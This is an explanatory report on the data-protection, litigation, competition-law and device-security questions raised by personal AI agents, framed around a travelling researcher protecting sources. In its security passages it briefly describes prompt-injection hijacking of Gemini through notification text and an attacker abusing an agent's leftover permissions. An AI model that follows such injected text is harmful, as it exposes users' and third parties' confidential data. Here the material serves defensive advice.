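The roles of controller and processor are harder to assign when an agent selects what to read. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, a processor may choose technical details such as the type of software, but the controller has to decide which data to process, about whom and for how long. An agent that monitors a mailbox all day and saves whatever seems useful makes many of these decisions while it runs. Because the researcher didn't make them, the provider that designed the agent has a weak claim to be merely following her instructions. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

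### Why the household exemption doesn't cover work

The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so someone who asks an agent to find her sister's new address doesn't have to send the sister a privacy notice. The exemption doesn't cover activities connected to professional or commercial work, so it doesn't apply to the researcher's interviews, even if she reads them on her own phone in the evening.

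The EU's Court of Justice interprets the household exemption from data protection law narrowly. The court refused to apply it in *Lindqvist* (2003) to a church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public website, and in *Ryneš* (2014) to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. A journalist who connects one agent to her private and work accounts can't rely on the exemption for her work mail. She also may not be able to tell which account each of the agent's notes came from.

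The exemption protects only the user. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so Meta can have duties towards the sister even if the user has none.

### What a controller has to do before connecting an agent

Every controller needs a lawful basis for using personal data. Consent is impractical here, because the researcher would have to ask everybody who might write to her. She would probably rely on legitimate interests instead. This requires that she has a genuine purpose, that she cannot achieve it in a less intrusive way, and that it is not outweighed by the interests of the people whose data she uses. Tracking hotel bookings is a genuine purpose, but an agent could do it from a folder of confirmation emails, so reading every message from her sources would probably fail the test. Data on health, political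 opinions and other sensitive matters need a further ground, such as explicit consent.

Journalists have more freedom, because British law exempts work for publication from much of the UK GDPR if the journalist reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that complying would be incompatible with journalism. The exemption doesn't remove the duty to keep data secure, and it is very unlikely to excuse giving an agent access to sources' messages so that it can book a hotel.

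Data minimisation means using only the data that the purpose requires. An agent that reads everything in case some of it proves useful almost inevitably conflicts with this principle.

The law also entitles people to know who uses their data. A controller that gets someone's data from another person generally has to tell the person the data is about within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Niamh Sweeney, one of Ireland's data protection commissioners, said in November that informing third parties, or letting them refuse, is much harder when they have no idea that an agent might collect their data. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported her remarks, citing Politico.

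A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of why the processing is necessary, how it could harm people and what the controller will do about it. The law requires one when the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. A hospital that gave an agent access to patient records would almost certainly need one, while a doctor who practises alone might not. The assessment can also become outdated, because, as Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) warns, a product update can change the legal analysis by giving an agent a new source of data or reducing human oversight. It advises businesses to specify in the contract who may approve such changes.

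Sending data abroad requires a further safeguard. An American provider can receive European data if it has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, or under standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an employee who opens her employer's files on a business trip abroad isn't transferring them. But if her agent sends one of those files to a provider in another country, the transfer rules may apply, even if she is working from home.

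### What regulators said about agents in 2026

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began collecting evidence on agents in October. At the same time, it announced that ten AI developers, including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had made or promised changes to their data protection practices. It also said it would not accept the defence that an agent had acted autonomously.

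Malcolm (2026), an executive director at the ICO, set out the regulator's expectations on 24 November in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*. Companies have to build privacy into an agent from the start and be able to show that they comply. The ICO will act against those that rush to market without meaningful user controls. Malcolm also conceded that agents raise new legal questions, for example about permissions that change as the agent works. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

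Until then, the advice to users is to connect few accounts, check what the agent remembers and think carefully before giving it other people's information. This is sensible, but it relies on the user to protect the editor's daughter, and the user may have no legal duty towards her.

Meta launched Muse in the UK on the same day. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the regulator can monitor the product as it develops, along with users' feedback. The scheme doesn't mean the ICO has approved Muse, and the statement doesn't specify what Meta must report or how often. It may still let the regulator spot a problem before users complain. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant* reports that Meta made its consumer terms fairer after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority,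 which now intends to examine how Muse works in practice.

### Agent records as evidence

Data protection law limits what data companies may keep, but a lawsuit can require them to keep it longer and hand it over. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery.

Arnold & Porter explain that an agent's history is rich evidence because it shows in sequence, often alongside the user's own instructions, what an opponent would otherwise have to piece together from separate mailboxes, calendars and apps. They add that a morning briefing may show how a person weighed work against private obligations. But the agent wrote the briefing, so it is better evidence of what the user could have read that morning than of what she considered important.

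The same records can expose people outside the dispute. If a patient sues a hospital and a doctor's agent has listed that patient's appointment in a briefing with those of other patients, someone has to redact the other patients' details line by line.

A party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Suppose the doctor's personal agent drafted an email to the patient. The hospital has the email if it left from the hospital's system, but the doctor's instructions, the earlier drafts and the record of her approval are in her own account with the AI provider. Whether the hospital controls those records depends partly on the court. Some American courts require a legal right to obtain a document, while others require only the practical ability to get it. Employee handbooks and personal-device policies often give the employer a right to business data, which may establish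 control. Without such a policy, a court that applies the practical test could consider whether the doctor would hand over the records if her employer asked. The patient's lawyers can also subpoena the doctor.

A hospital that controls such records must preserve them once it expects a lawsuit, which is difficult if it doesn't know which doctors use an agent.

In England, parties must disclose documents they have a right to possess, inspect or copy. In *Phones 4U v EE* (2021), the Court of Appeal upheld an order requiring companies to ask current and former staff to let independent experts search their personal devices for work messages. The staff were free to refuse. A court could presumably make a similar order about AI agent accounts.

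The researcher controls her account, since she can open the agent's history herself. If the man described in chapter three threatens to sue her, she has to stop deleting relevant material. Clearing the agent's memory before a trip is normally a reasonable precaution, but after such a threat it could lead to court penalties.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit between other parties can also stop a user's data from being deleted. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its Enterprise or Edu products.

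Wang rejected a user's attempt to intervene, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

The dispute then moved from preserving logs to disclosing them. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that identified the users, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names protects most people reasonably well, but it helps much less when a conversation includes, for example, a page about a man at the port authority who is free on Thursday evening, because his colleagues might recognise him.

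OpenAI was a party to this case, so the publishers could demand its records directly. Litigants usually find it harder to get a user's conversations from a provider that is not a party. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, generally bars email and storage providers from giving private litigants the content of users' messages, so litigants have to ask the user instead. It is unsettled how far the law covers companies that run agents.

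### Government demands on providers

US investigators generally need a warrant to get message content from a provider, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the user. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's data.

Storing the data in Europe doesn't prevent such demands. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data it controls, wherever the servers are. European authorities gained a comparable tool on 18 August 2026, when the EU's e-Evidence Regulation took effect. An authority in one member state can now order a covered provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation has safeguards for professional privilege and press freedom, but the provider may not know that an account belongs to a journalist.

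Signal's Udbhav Tiwari warned in November that governments could ask technology companies for the data their AI agents collect and would no longer need to break end-to-end encryption or install malware. Antena 3 reports that he said the possibility of billions of devices spying on their users made Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance look like a joke. Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment.

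He is right about the easiest route to the data. When American prosecutors demanded a user's records from Signal in 2021, it could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. A hosted agent that has read the same person's Signal notifications may have the senders' names and the message text, in a form its provider can search. Past demands also suggest that governments look for a readable copy. In early 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users.

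But a company ordered to hand over data can provide only what it has. If Siri AI processes a message on the phone, or on a server that erases it immediately, Apple has nothing to hand over. To get later messages, a government would have to make Apple change its software. Apple resisted a similar demand from the FBI in 2016, and the dispute ended without a ruling on whether the government could force it to comply. Tiwari's warning therefore applies more to hosted agents with long-term memory than to the built-in agents that Signal mainly criticises.

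There also seems to be no public record of a government demanding a built-in agent's data. A warrant for one account is much narrower than mass surveillance, at least in countries whose courts check such requests. But the researcher may be travelling in a country where courts don't check them and where her sources live.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

Competition law may increase the number of companies that hold such data. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates gatekeepers, the large platforms through which other businesses reach their customers. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies access, free of charge, to the same operating system features that their own services use. Gatekeepers may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the system.

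On 16 July 2026, the European Commission announced how Google must apply this rule to AI assistants (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The decision is binding but imposes no fine, and Google can challenge it in court. It covers 11 Android features, which Google must open by 1 August 2027, with one addition due a year later (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). The user must consent in every case.

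Google may require an assistant to be certified before it uses five of the features. The table lists these five and the unrestricted feature that matters most for confidential material.

| Android feature | What a rival assistant could reach | Certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central app data | Data that apps and the user have chosen to share | Google may require it |
| Context-aware intelligence | Screen contents and sensor data, for unprompted suggestions | Google may require it |
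| Structured integration | Actions inside apps, including reading Gmail and text messages | Google may require it |
| Screen automation | Other apps, which it operates in a separate virtual window | Google may require it |
| System integration | Settings, notifications and screenshots | Google may require it |
| Ambient data | Microphone, camera, screen and location, continuously | Not required |

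According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), Google will write the certification criteria, within limits, and independent bodies can certify assistants. They may check whether an assistant asks again before sensitive actions, limits accidental disclosure and resists attacks such as manipulated input. Users can waive the certification requirement for a particular assistant, and Google may not hide that option in its developer settings.

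Apps will be able to block sensitive views when an assistant operates them through screen automation. This would give Signal part of the control it has asked for. However, the decision permits but does not require Google to let developers withhold an app's content from unprompted suggestions.

### Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI

Apple chose not to release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and it blames regulators for rejecting all its proposals (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). One proposal was the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which rival assistants could have safely used the same capabilities as Siri AI (MacRumors, *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's*, 2026). In Apple's view, the Commission wants it to give any assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps, which Apple calls an "extreme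 interpretation" of the law (MLex, *Apple blames EU gatekeeper rules for delaying rollout of Siri AI*, 2026).

The Commission replied that nothing in the DMA prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption. The two accounts may partly describe the same proposal, since PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple's Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* reports that Apple proposed an 18-month transition, while the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, spoke of an exemption for at least 18 months. Regnier objected that an exemption would deny other assistants an equal chance with iPhone users, according to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026).

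Lefebvre notes in *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) that Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU because macOS isn't a gatekeeper system. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that talks about the iPhone were continuing in early November, without an agreement or a launch date. Google, by contrast, released Gemini's features in Europe first and is now adapting them to the EU's decision, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026).

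### Does opening the system make it less secure?

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argues that phone makers vet assistants today and that the decision removes this protection. Research by the security company SafeBreach supports his concern. It was able to hijack Gemini through text in notifications, without a malicious app on the phone, until Google introduced a defence in November 2025. Assistants that gain access to notifications take on the same risk, and some will come from companies with less money for security. Muse could not read Signal on an iPhone, which also supports Apple's position.

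The SafeBreach attack also shows that keeping rivals out didn't make Google's assistant safe. Installed agents can already read Android notifications, so a certified interface that lets an app hide sensitive views could be an improvement. Opening the system might also help assistants that run entirely on the phone, because the decision gives rivals equal use of the on-device models and more freedom to run their own.

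Walker's complaint about missing safeguards is weaker than it was in the spring, because the Commission has since added restricted features and a certification programme, which its April draft lacked. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) considers this change hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which held that integrity did not include security and privacy in general. It suggests that the Commission may see agents as a greater risk than the connected devices at issue in that case. It also criticises terms such as "adequately hardened", which Google will apply to its own competitors, as too vague to test.

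For confidential work, the main weakness of certification is its limited scope. An assistant can follow the screen and microphone in the background without certification, provided the user agrees. Google can still require encryption, and it can ask the Commission to add ambient data to the restricted features. But users would learn little from even a perfect certificate about the provider's terms on training or its response to a warrant.

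### Amazon v. Perplexity

The DMA concerns access to the operating system. The operator of a website or online service may also object when a user sends an agent there with her own login.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which required it to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A federal judge in California blocked the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026.

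The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the ban on 4 August. It held that users had "accessed" Amazon with Perplexity's tool and that Perplexity itself probably had not, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court, and Amazon could still win.

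The ruling concerns a temporary ban under computer-crime law, so it doesn't establish that a user's consent lets an agent into any service. It also leaves open whether users break a service's terms by sending an agent there. Amazon may also be able to block the agent technically.

If the user is the one who enters the service, a doctor who lets an agent into her hospital's records system can't easily blame the agent's provider for the access. She probably commits no computer crime if she has a right to open those records herself, since the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't cover the misuse of access a person already has. The hospital could still discipline her for breaking its rules, and if the agent sent the records to a company without the necessary contract, patient privacy law would also apply.

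## Preparing devices for confidential work on the move

The researcher leaves in two weeks and has to make most of her security decisions before then. Once an officer has her laptop, or a stranger's document has hijacked her agent, she can no longer choose what the officer or attacker will find. She can't choose devices sensibly until she knows what they have to hold, so she first decides what material to take.

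### Sorting the material by harm

For each item, she asks what would happen if someone hostile read it. File type is a poor guide to the risk, because one calendar entry can expose a source faster than an hour of recordings.

| Material | Worst likely result of disclosure | May an agent read it? | During the trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of real names | A source's arrest | No | At home, on an encrypted drive |
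| Earlier interviews | Identification of a source | No | At home |
| Signal thread | Identification of a source | No | On the phone, with a short deletion timer |
| Lawyer's advice | A weaker position in a lawsuit | No | In a mailbox she doesn't open while travelling |
| Draft report | Clues to sources, or early publication | Only a version without identifying details | On the laptop, in that version |
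| Bookings and published articles | Her route and interests | Yes | In an account made for the trip |

Items that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. A train ticket, a hotel booking and a blocked-out Thursday evening may together show who she is visiting, so she keeps meetings with sources out of any calendar an agent can read. She will probably still misjudge something, so she should treat doubtful items as dangerous.

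### Deciding what no agent may read

A good test is whether anyone could repair the damage an agent might cause. Money can fix a wrong hotel booking, but a source's name can't be made secret again after it leaks.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all before giving it to an agent. Similarly, Freedom of the Press Foundation says journalists should avoid agents on any device or network that handles highly sensitive information.

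A rule for a whole device is easier to follow than a rule for each file, because the researcher doesn't have to classify a new recording when she is tired. Her professional duties and consent forms may require something stricter. The rule doesn't cover her sources' devices.

### Choosing devices and accounts

Anderson (2026), in *Protecting devices from theft, loss, damage, and seizure*, offers journalists a short quiz about how often they travel, how hostile their assignments are, and how much time and money they have. High scorers should consider a special-purpose phone and laptop, while those in the middle can put a clean disk image (a fresh copy of the system without their old data) on their usual device. But a reporter in great danger who has no money may get the same advice as one in little danger. Danger should count for more than budget, particularly since The Intercept's *How to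 Keep ICE Agents Out of Your Phone at the Airport* (2026) notes that a wiped and reused old phone will do.

The researcher takes a refurbished laptop and a wiped phone, neither of which has an agent installed. She uses an old tablet to reach a hosted agent for travel arrangements. A checklist from EFF and Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests a Chromebook as a cheap alternative for people who work mainly on websites, but she would have to check whether the Chromebook she chose comes with Gemini built in.

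Before wiping anything, she makes a backup and checks that she can restore it. She then creates new accounts for the trip, because signing in to her usual ones could sync the wiped data back. As *Device minimization and border crossings in Asia* puts it, a wiped phone with live cloud sync "is not actually minimized".

Experts disagree about how professionals should travel with files they can't leave behind. The Intercept recommends encrypting them, uploading them to a cloud drive, deleting them from the device and downloading them on arrival. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *ERT Device Security Checklist* says to move sensitive data to an encrypted external drive. Anderson wants extremely sensitive data kept "close to home", because a provider may receive a legal demand and a government may store encrypted files until it can break them.

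Carrying files on a drive and storing them in the cloud involve different risks. An officer can seize a drive and demand its password, while a cloud provider can hand over only unreadable data if a traveler encrypted the files before uploading them. The cloud is probably better at the US border, where officers may examine only what is on the device. She may prefer the drive in a country that blocks foreign cloud services or can compel local ones to hand over data. In either case, she doesn't need to bring her old interviews.

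Someone who needs to bring interview recordings home from a trip can encrypt each one with a public key, which can lock a file but not unlock it, and leave the matching private key with a colleague. Once she deletes the unencrypted original, neither she nor anyone who forces her to cooperate can open the recording. But this also means she can't check a quotation on the train, and an officer may not believe that she can't open the file.

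### Setting the controls

She installs updates before changing any settings, because an update can let a built-in agent read more data. She then turns off the built-in agents or blocks their access to her sensitive apps, hides the text of notifications, and denies broad permissions to any software that requests them. Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that Apple's AI features are fairly easy to disable and Google's are much harder, which is a reason to use an iPhone if she has the choice.

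A professional can quickly test her settings for mistakes. She saves a fake transcript containing an invented name, sends herself a Signal message containing another, and asks each agent on her devices about both people. If an agent finds either name, one of the controls isn't working. If it finds neither, the controls may still have failed, since the agent may have access but not have searched. Even correct settings won't protect her from a software flaw.

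### Planning for loss or a search

She prints her boarding passes and her lawyer's number so that the phone can stay off at the airport. She also replaces fingerprint and face unlocking with a long passcode. Before the trip, she asks her lawyer whether to give that passcode to an officer, because the penalty for refusing depends on the country and her citizenship. If she decides to unlock a device, EFF's checklist advises her to ask to type the passcode herself.

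The checklist also suggests arranging for a colleague to help with passwords remotely. If a thief takes the researcher's devices, the colleague should work in this order:

1. Sign the hosted agent out on every device and disconnect its connectors, at the mail service as well as in the agent. A connector may keep working after a password change.
2. Change the mailbox password and end all open sessions.
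3. Lock or erase the missing devices.

If officials have the devices, the colleague should talk to the lawyer before taking any of these steps and shouldn't erase anything. In the United States, destroying property to prevent a lawful seizure is a federal crime.

The researcher should ask the officers for a custody receipt and write down what she saw. If they connected an unlocked phone to other equipment, they may have copied its data, and she cannot retrieve the copy by taking precautions later.

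### Reviewing everything on return

Any device that officers took out of her sight may have been altered, so she doesn't connect it to her home or office network. She gets her recordings from the encrypted uploads and changes her passwords on a computer that stayed at home. She then wipes the travel devices, but stops using any that officers kept, since wiping may not remove every kind of tampering. If a search could have exposed a source, she warns that person through a different channel.

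The agent needs its own review because access granted for one trip tends to remain after the trip ends. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical company that checks its purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool can use those permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The researcher disconnects the travel mailbox, deletes what the agent remembers about the trip, and cancels any approval marked "always". If she expects a lawsuit, she asks her lawyer before deleting anything.

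### Three arrangements compared

The researcher keeps agents off the devices that hold her sources' words and uses a confined agent for her bookings. An employer might offer a third arrangement, an agent that the organisation manages.

| Arrangement | Protection | Cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agent on the device | No agent there to hijack, search or make mistakes | Slower work, with no automatic search or drafting | She uses an unapproved agent under deadline, or an update turns one on |
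| Agent confined to its own device or user account | Limits a hijacked agent to what is there | A second device or constant switching | She connects her main mailbox or copies over a sensitive file "just this once" |
| Organisation-managed agent under enterprise terms | Contract limits on training and disclosure; central control of connectors | Licences and IT staff; the employer may see her activity | Access is too broad, and one mistake affects everyone |

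Banning agents from devices gives the strongest protection only while people follow the ban. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November about "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A lawyer who has to read 300 pages overnight in a hotel has a strong reason to break a ban, and would probably use a consumer product to do it.

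A separate device confines an agent better than a separate user account on the same laptop. On a well-configured computer, one user can't open another's private files, but a flaw in the operating system could make those files accessible, and a thief who takes the laptop gets both accounts. Confinement also depends on the skill of whoever sets it up. A scan by the security firm Bitdefender, cited by Mishcon de Reya, found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet, many with default settings.

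An enterprise agent suits a doctor or lawyer whose employer already holds the files under contract. It is less suitable for work that involves a source's identity, because an investigator may ask the employer first. The law firm Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) recommends approved enterprise tools for work on a lawsuit because they strengthen the claim to protection, though the logs remain subject to discovery. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* tells staff not to process university information in personal AI accounts and warns that university approval doesn't guarantee that data stay private.

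### Why a second device may not separate the data

For years, the standard way to keep work and private life apart was a separate work phone or laptop. Arnold & Porter give two reasons why this may no longer be enough. Personal agents are useful largely because they have access to both a person's work and private life, which gives people a reason to connect the two. A hosted agent also reaches information through accounts, regardless of which device the person is using.

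In one example, an employee's personal agent orders lunch for her and a client, then drafts the expense claim. Her private agent account now holds a record of company business, and a separate work laptop would not have prevented this.

The argument applies to hosted agents, but a separate device still protects against an installed agent. One software executive told IT Brew that companies should consider giving staff company devices or running personal ones through VPNs. But a VPN protects the connection between a device and a network, so it doesn't limit what an agent may read.

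To keep the data apart, the researcher has to ensure that no agent can reach both sets of accounts. She needs a separate agent account for each set, or an agent on one side only. She also has to remove links between the sets, such as automatic mail forwarding, a shared calendar or a password manager that holds both logins. Arnold & Porter note that Muse can already use login credentials that users share with it, and that password-manager integration is coming to both Muse and Claude Duet.

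Her university can enforce the separation by blocking connectors that link outside agents to work accounts. An agent that signs in through its own browser with her password could still get in, because its login looks like any other. The university can prevent this by accepting logins only from devices it has registered, which excludes an agent running on a computer in Meta's data centre.

### What device management can enforce

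Device-management software lets an organisation's administrators set rules for every enrolled laptop and phone. On a laptop the organisation owns, administrators can block named agents or, more strictly, allow only approved programs. They can also refuse an app Full Disk Access in advance and turn off Recall. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* tells staff that campus IT departments may block agents from being installed on university machines.

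A hosted agent needs only a browser tab, so a list of blocked programs doesn't stop it. Administrators have to block its website or restrict its connectors, usually in the online service's settings. Michigan State University disables third-party connectors in its version of ChatGPT by default and reviews exceptions case by case, according to ManageEngine, which sells IT management software.

Remote wiping works only if the device is online to receive the command, so a phone in airplane mode keeps its data. Wiping also doesn't delete what an agent has already sent to its provider.

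On a phone that belongs to the employee, the organisation usually controls only a separate work area. It can erase the work apps and stop people copying text out of them, and on Android it can keep private apps from reading work notifications. It normally can't see or remove the private apps, so if Signal is in the private area, it can't stop the researcher's own agent from reading her Signal notifications. The organisation has no control over a source's phone, and a hospital has none over the phone a patient uses to read a doctor's message.

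### Where the guidance disagrees, and what anyone has tested

Universities disagree about whether to ban AI agents. The University of Helsinki (2026) has prohibited OpenClaw and similar personal agents on centrally managed devices since 7 May. Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026) bans AI browsers even on private devices when they are on the university's network. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (2026) tells users not to install OpenClaw on machines connected to the campus network and forbids processing any personal data with such agents.

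Helsinki's rule still applies to a travelling researcher's managed laptop in a hotel, while a rule about the campus network stops covering her private phone when she leaves campus. Hong Kong's ban on processing personal data applies on any network, but no software enforces it on a private phone.

Imperial College London's *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?* argues that universities should govern AI agents rather than prohibit them, by defining what agents may read and who is responsible for their actions. It warns that institutions that wait will lose a competitive advantage. Its examples include synthesizing literature and drafting code, which often involve no confidential material, so a university could follow this advice and still ban agents from reading interview transcripts.

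Governments also differ in how they restrict agents. Chinese authorities told state agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). The NCSC's advice of 20 August allows organisations to run agents with sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

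Little of this advice covers a professional who travels with an AI agent. The security agencies write for organisations that run agents, and the border checklists for journalists and researchers mostly cover the risks from border officers and thieves. Bar associations mostly address confidentiality and privilege. A report by the New York City Bar Association, for example, stresses the lawyer's role in drafting and reviewing the privacy policies that a privilege claim may depend on. Such a professional has to combine the three kinds of advice themselves, and nobody seems to have tested the combination.

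During a search, FBI agents used Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson's finger to unlock a laptop that was already on, which supports the advice to turn off fingerprint unlocking and shut devices down.

Deleting material has a more mixed record. Alistair Kitchen, an Australian journalist, deleted his reporting on protests at Columbia University before flying to Los Angeles in June 2025. Freedom of the Press Foundation says officers still held him for hours because of that reporting, and concludes that the advice on preparing a phone made little difference. That is true of his detention, since officers can learn about published work without opening a phone, but deletion may still protect a source whose name was never published.
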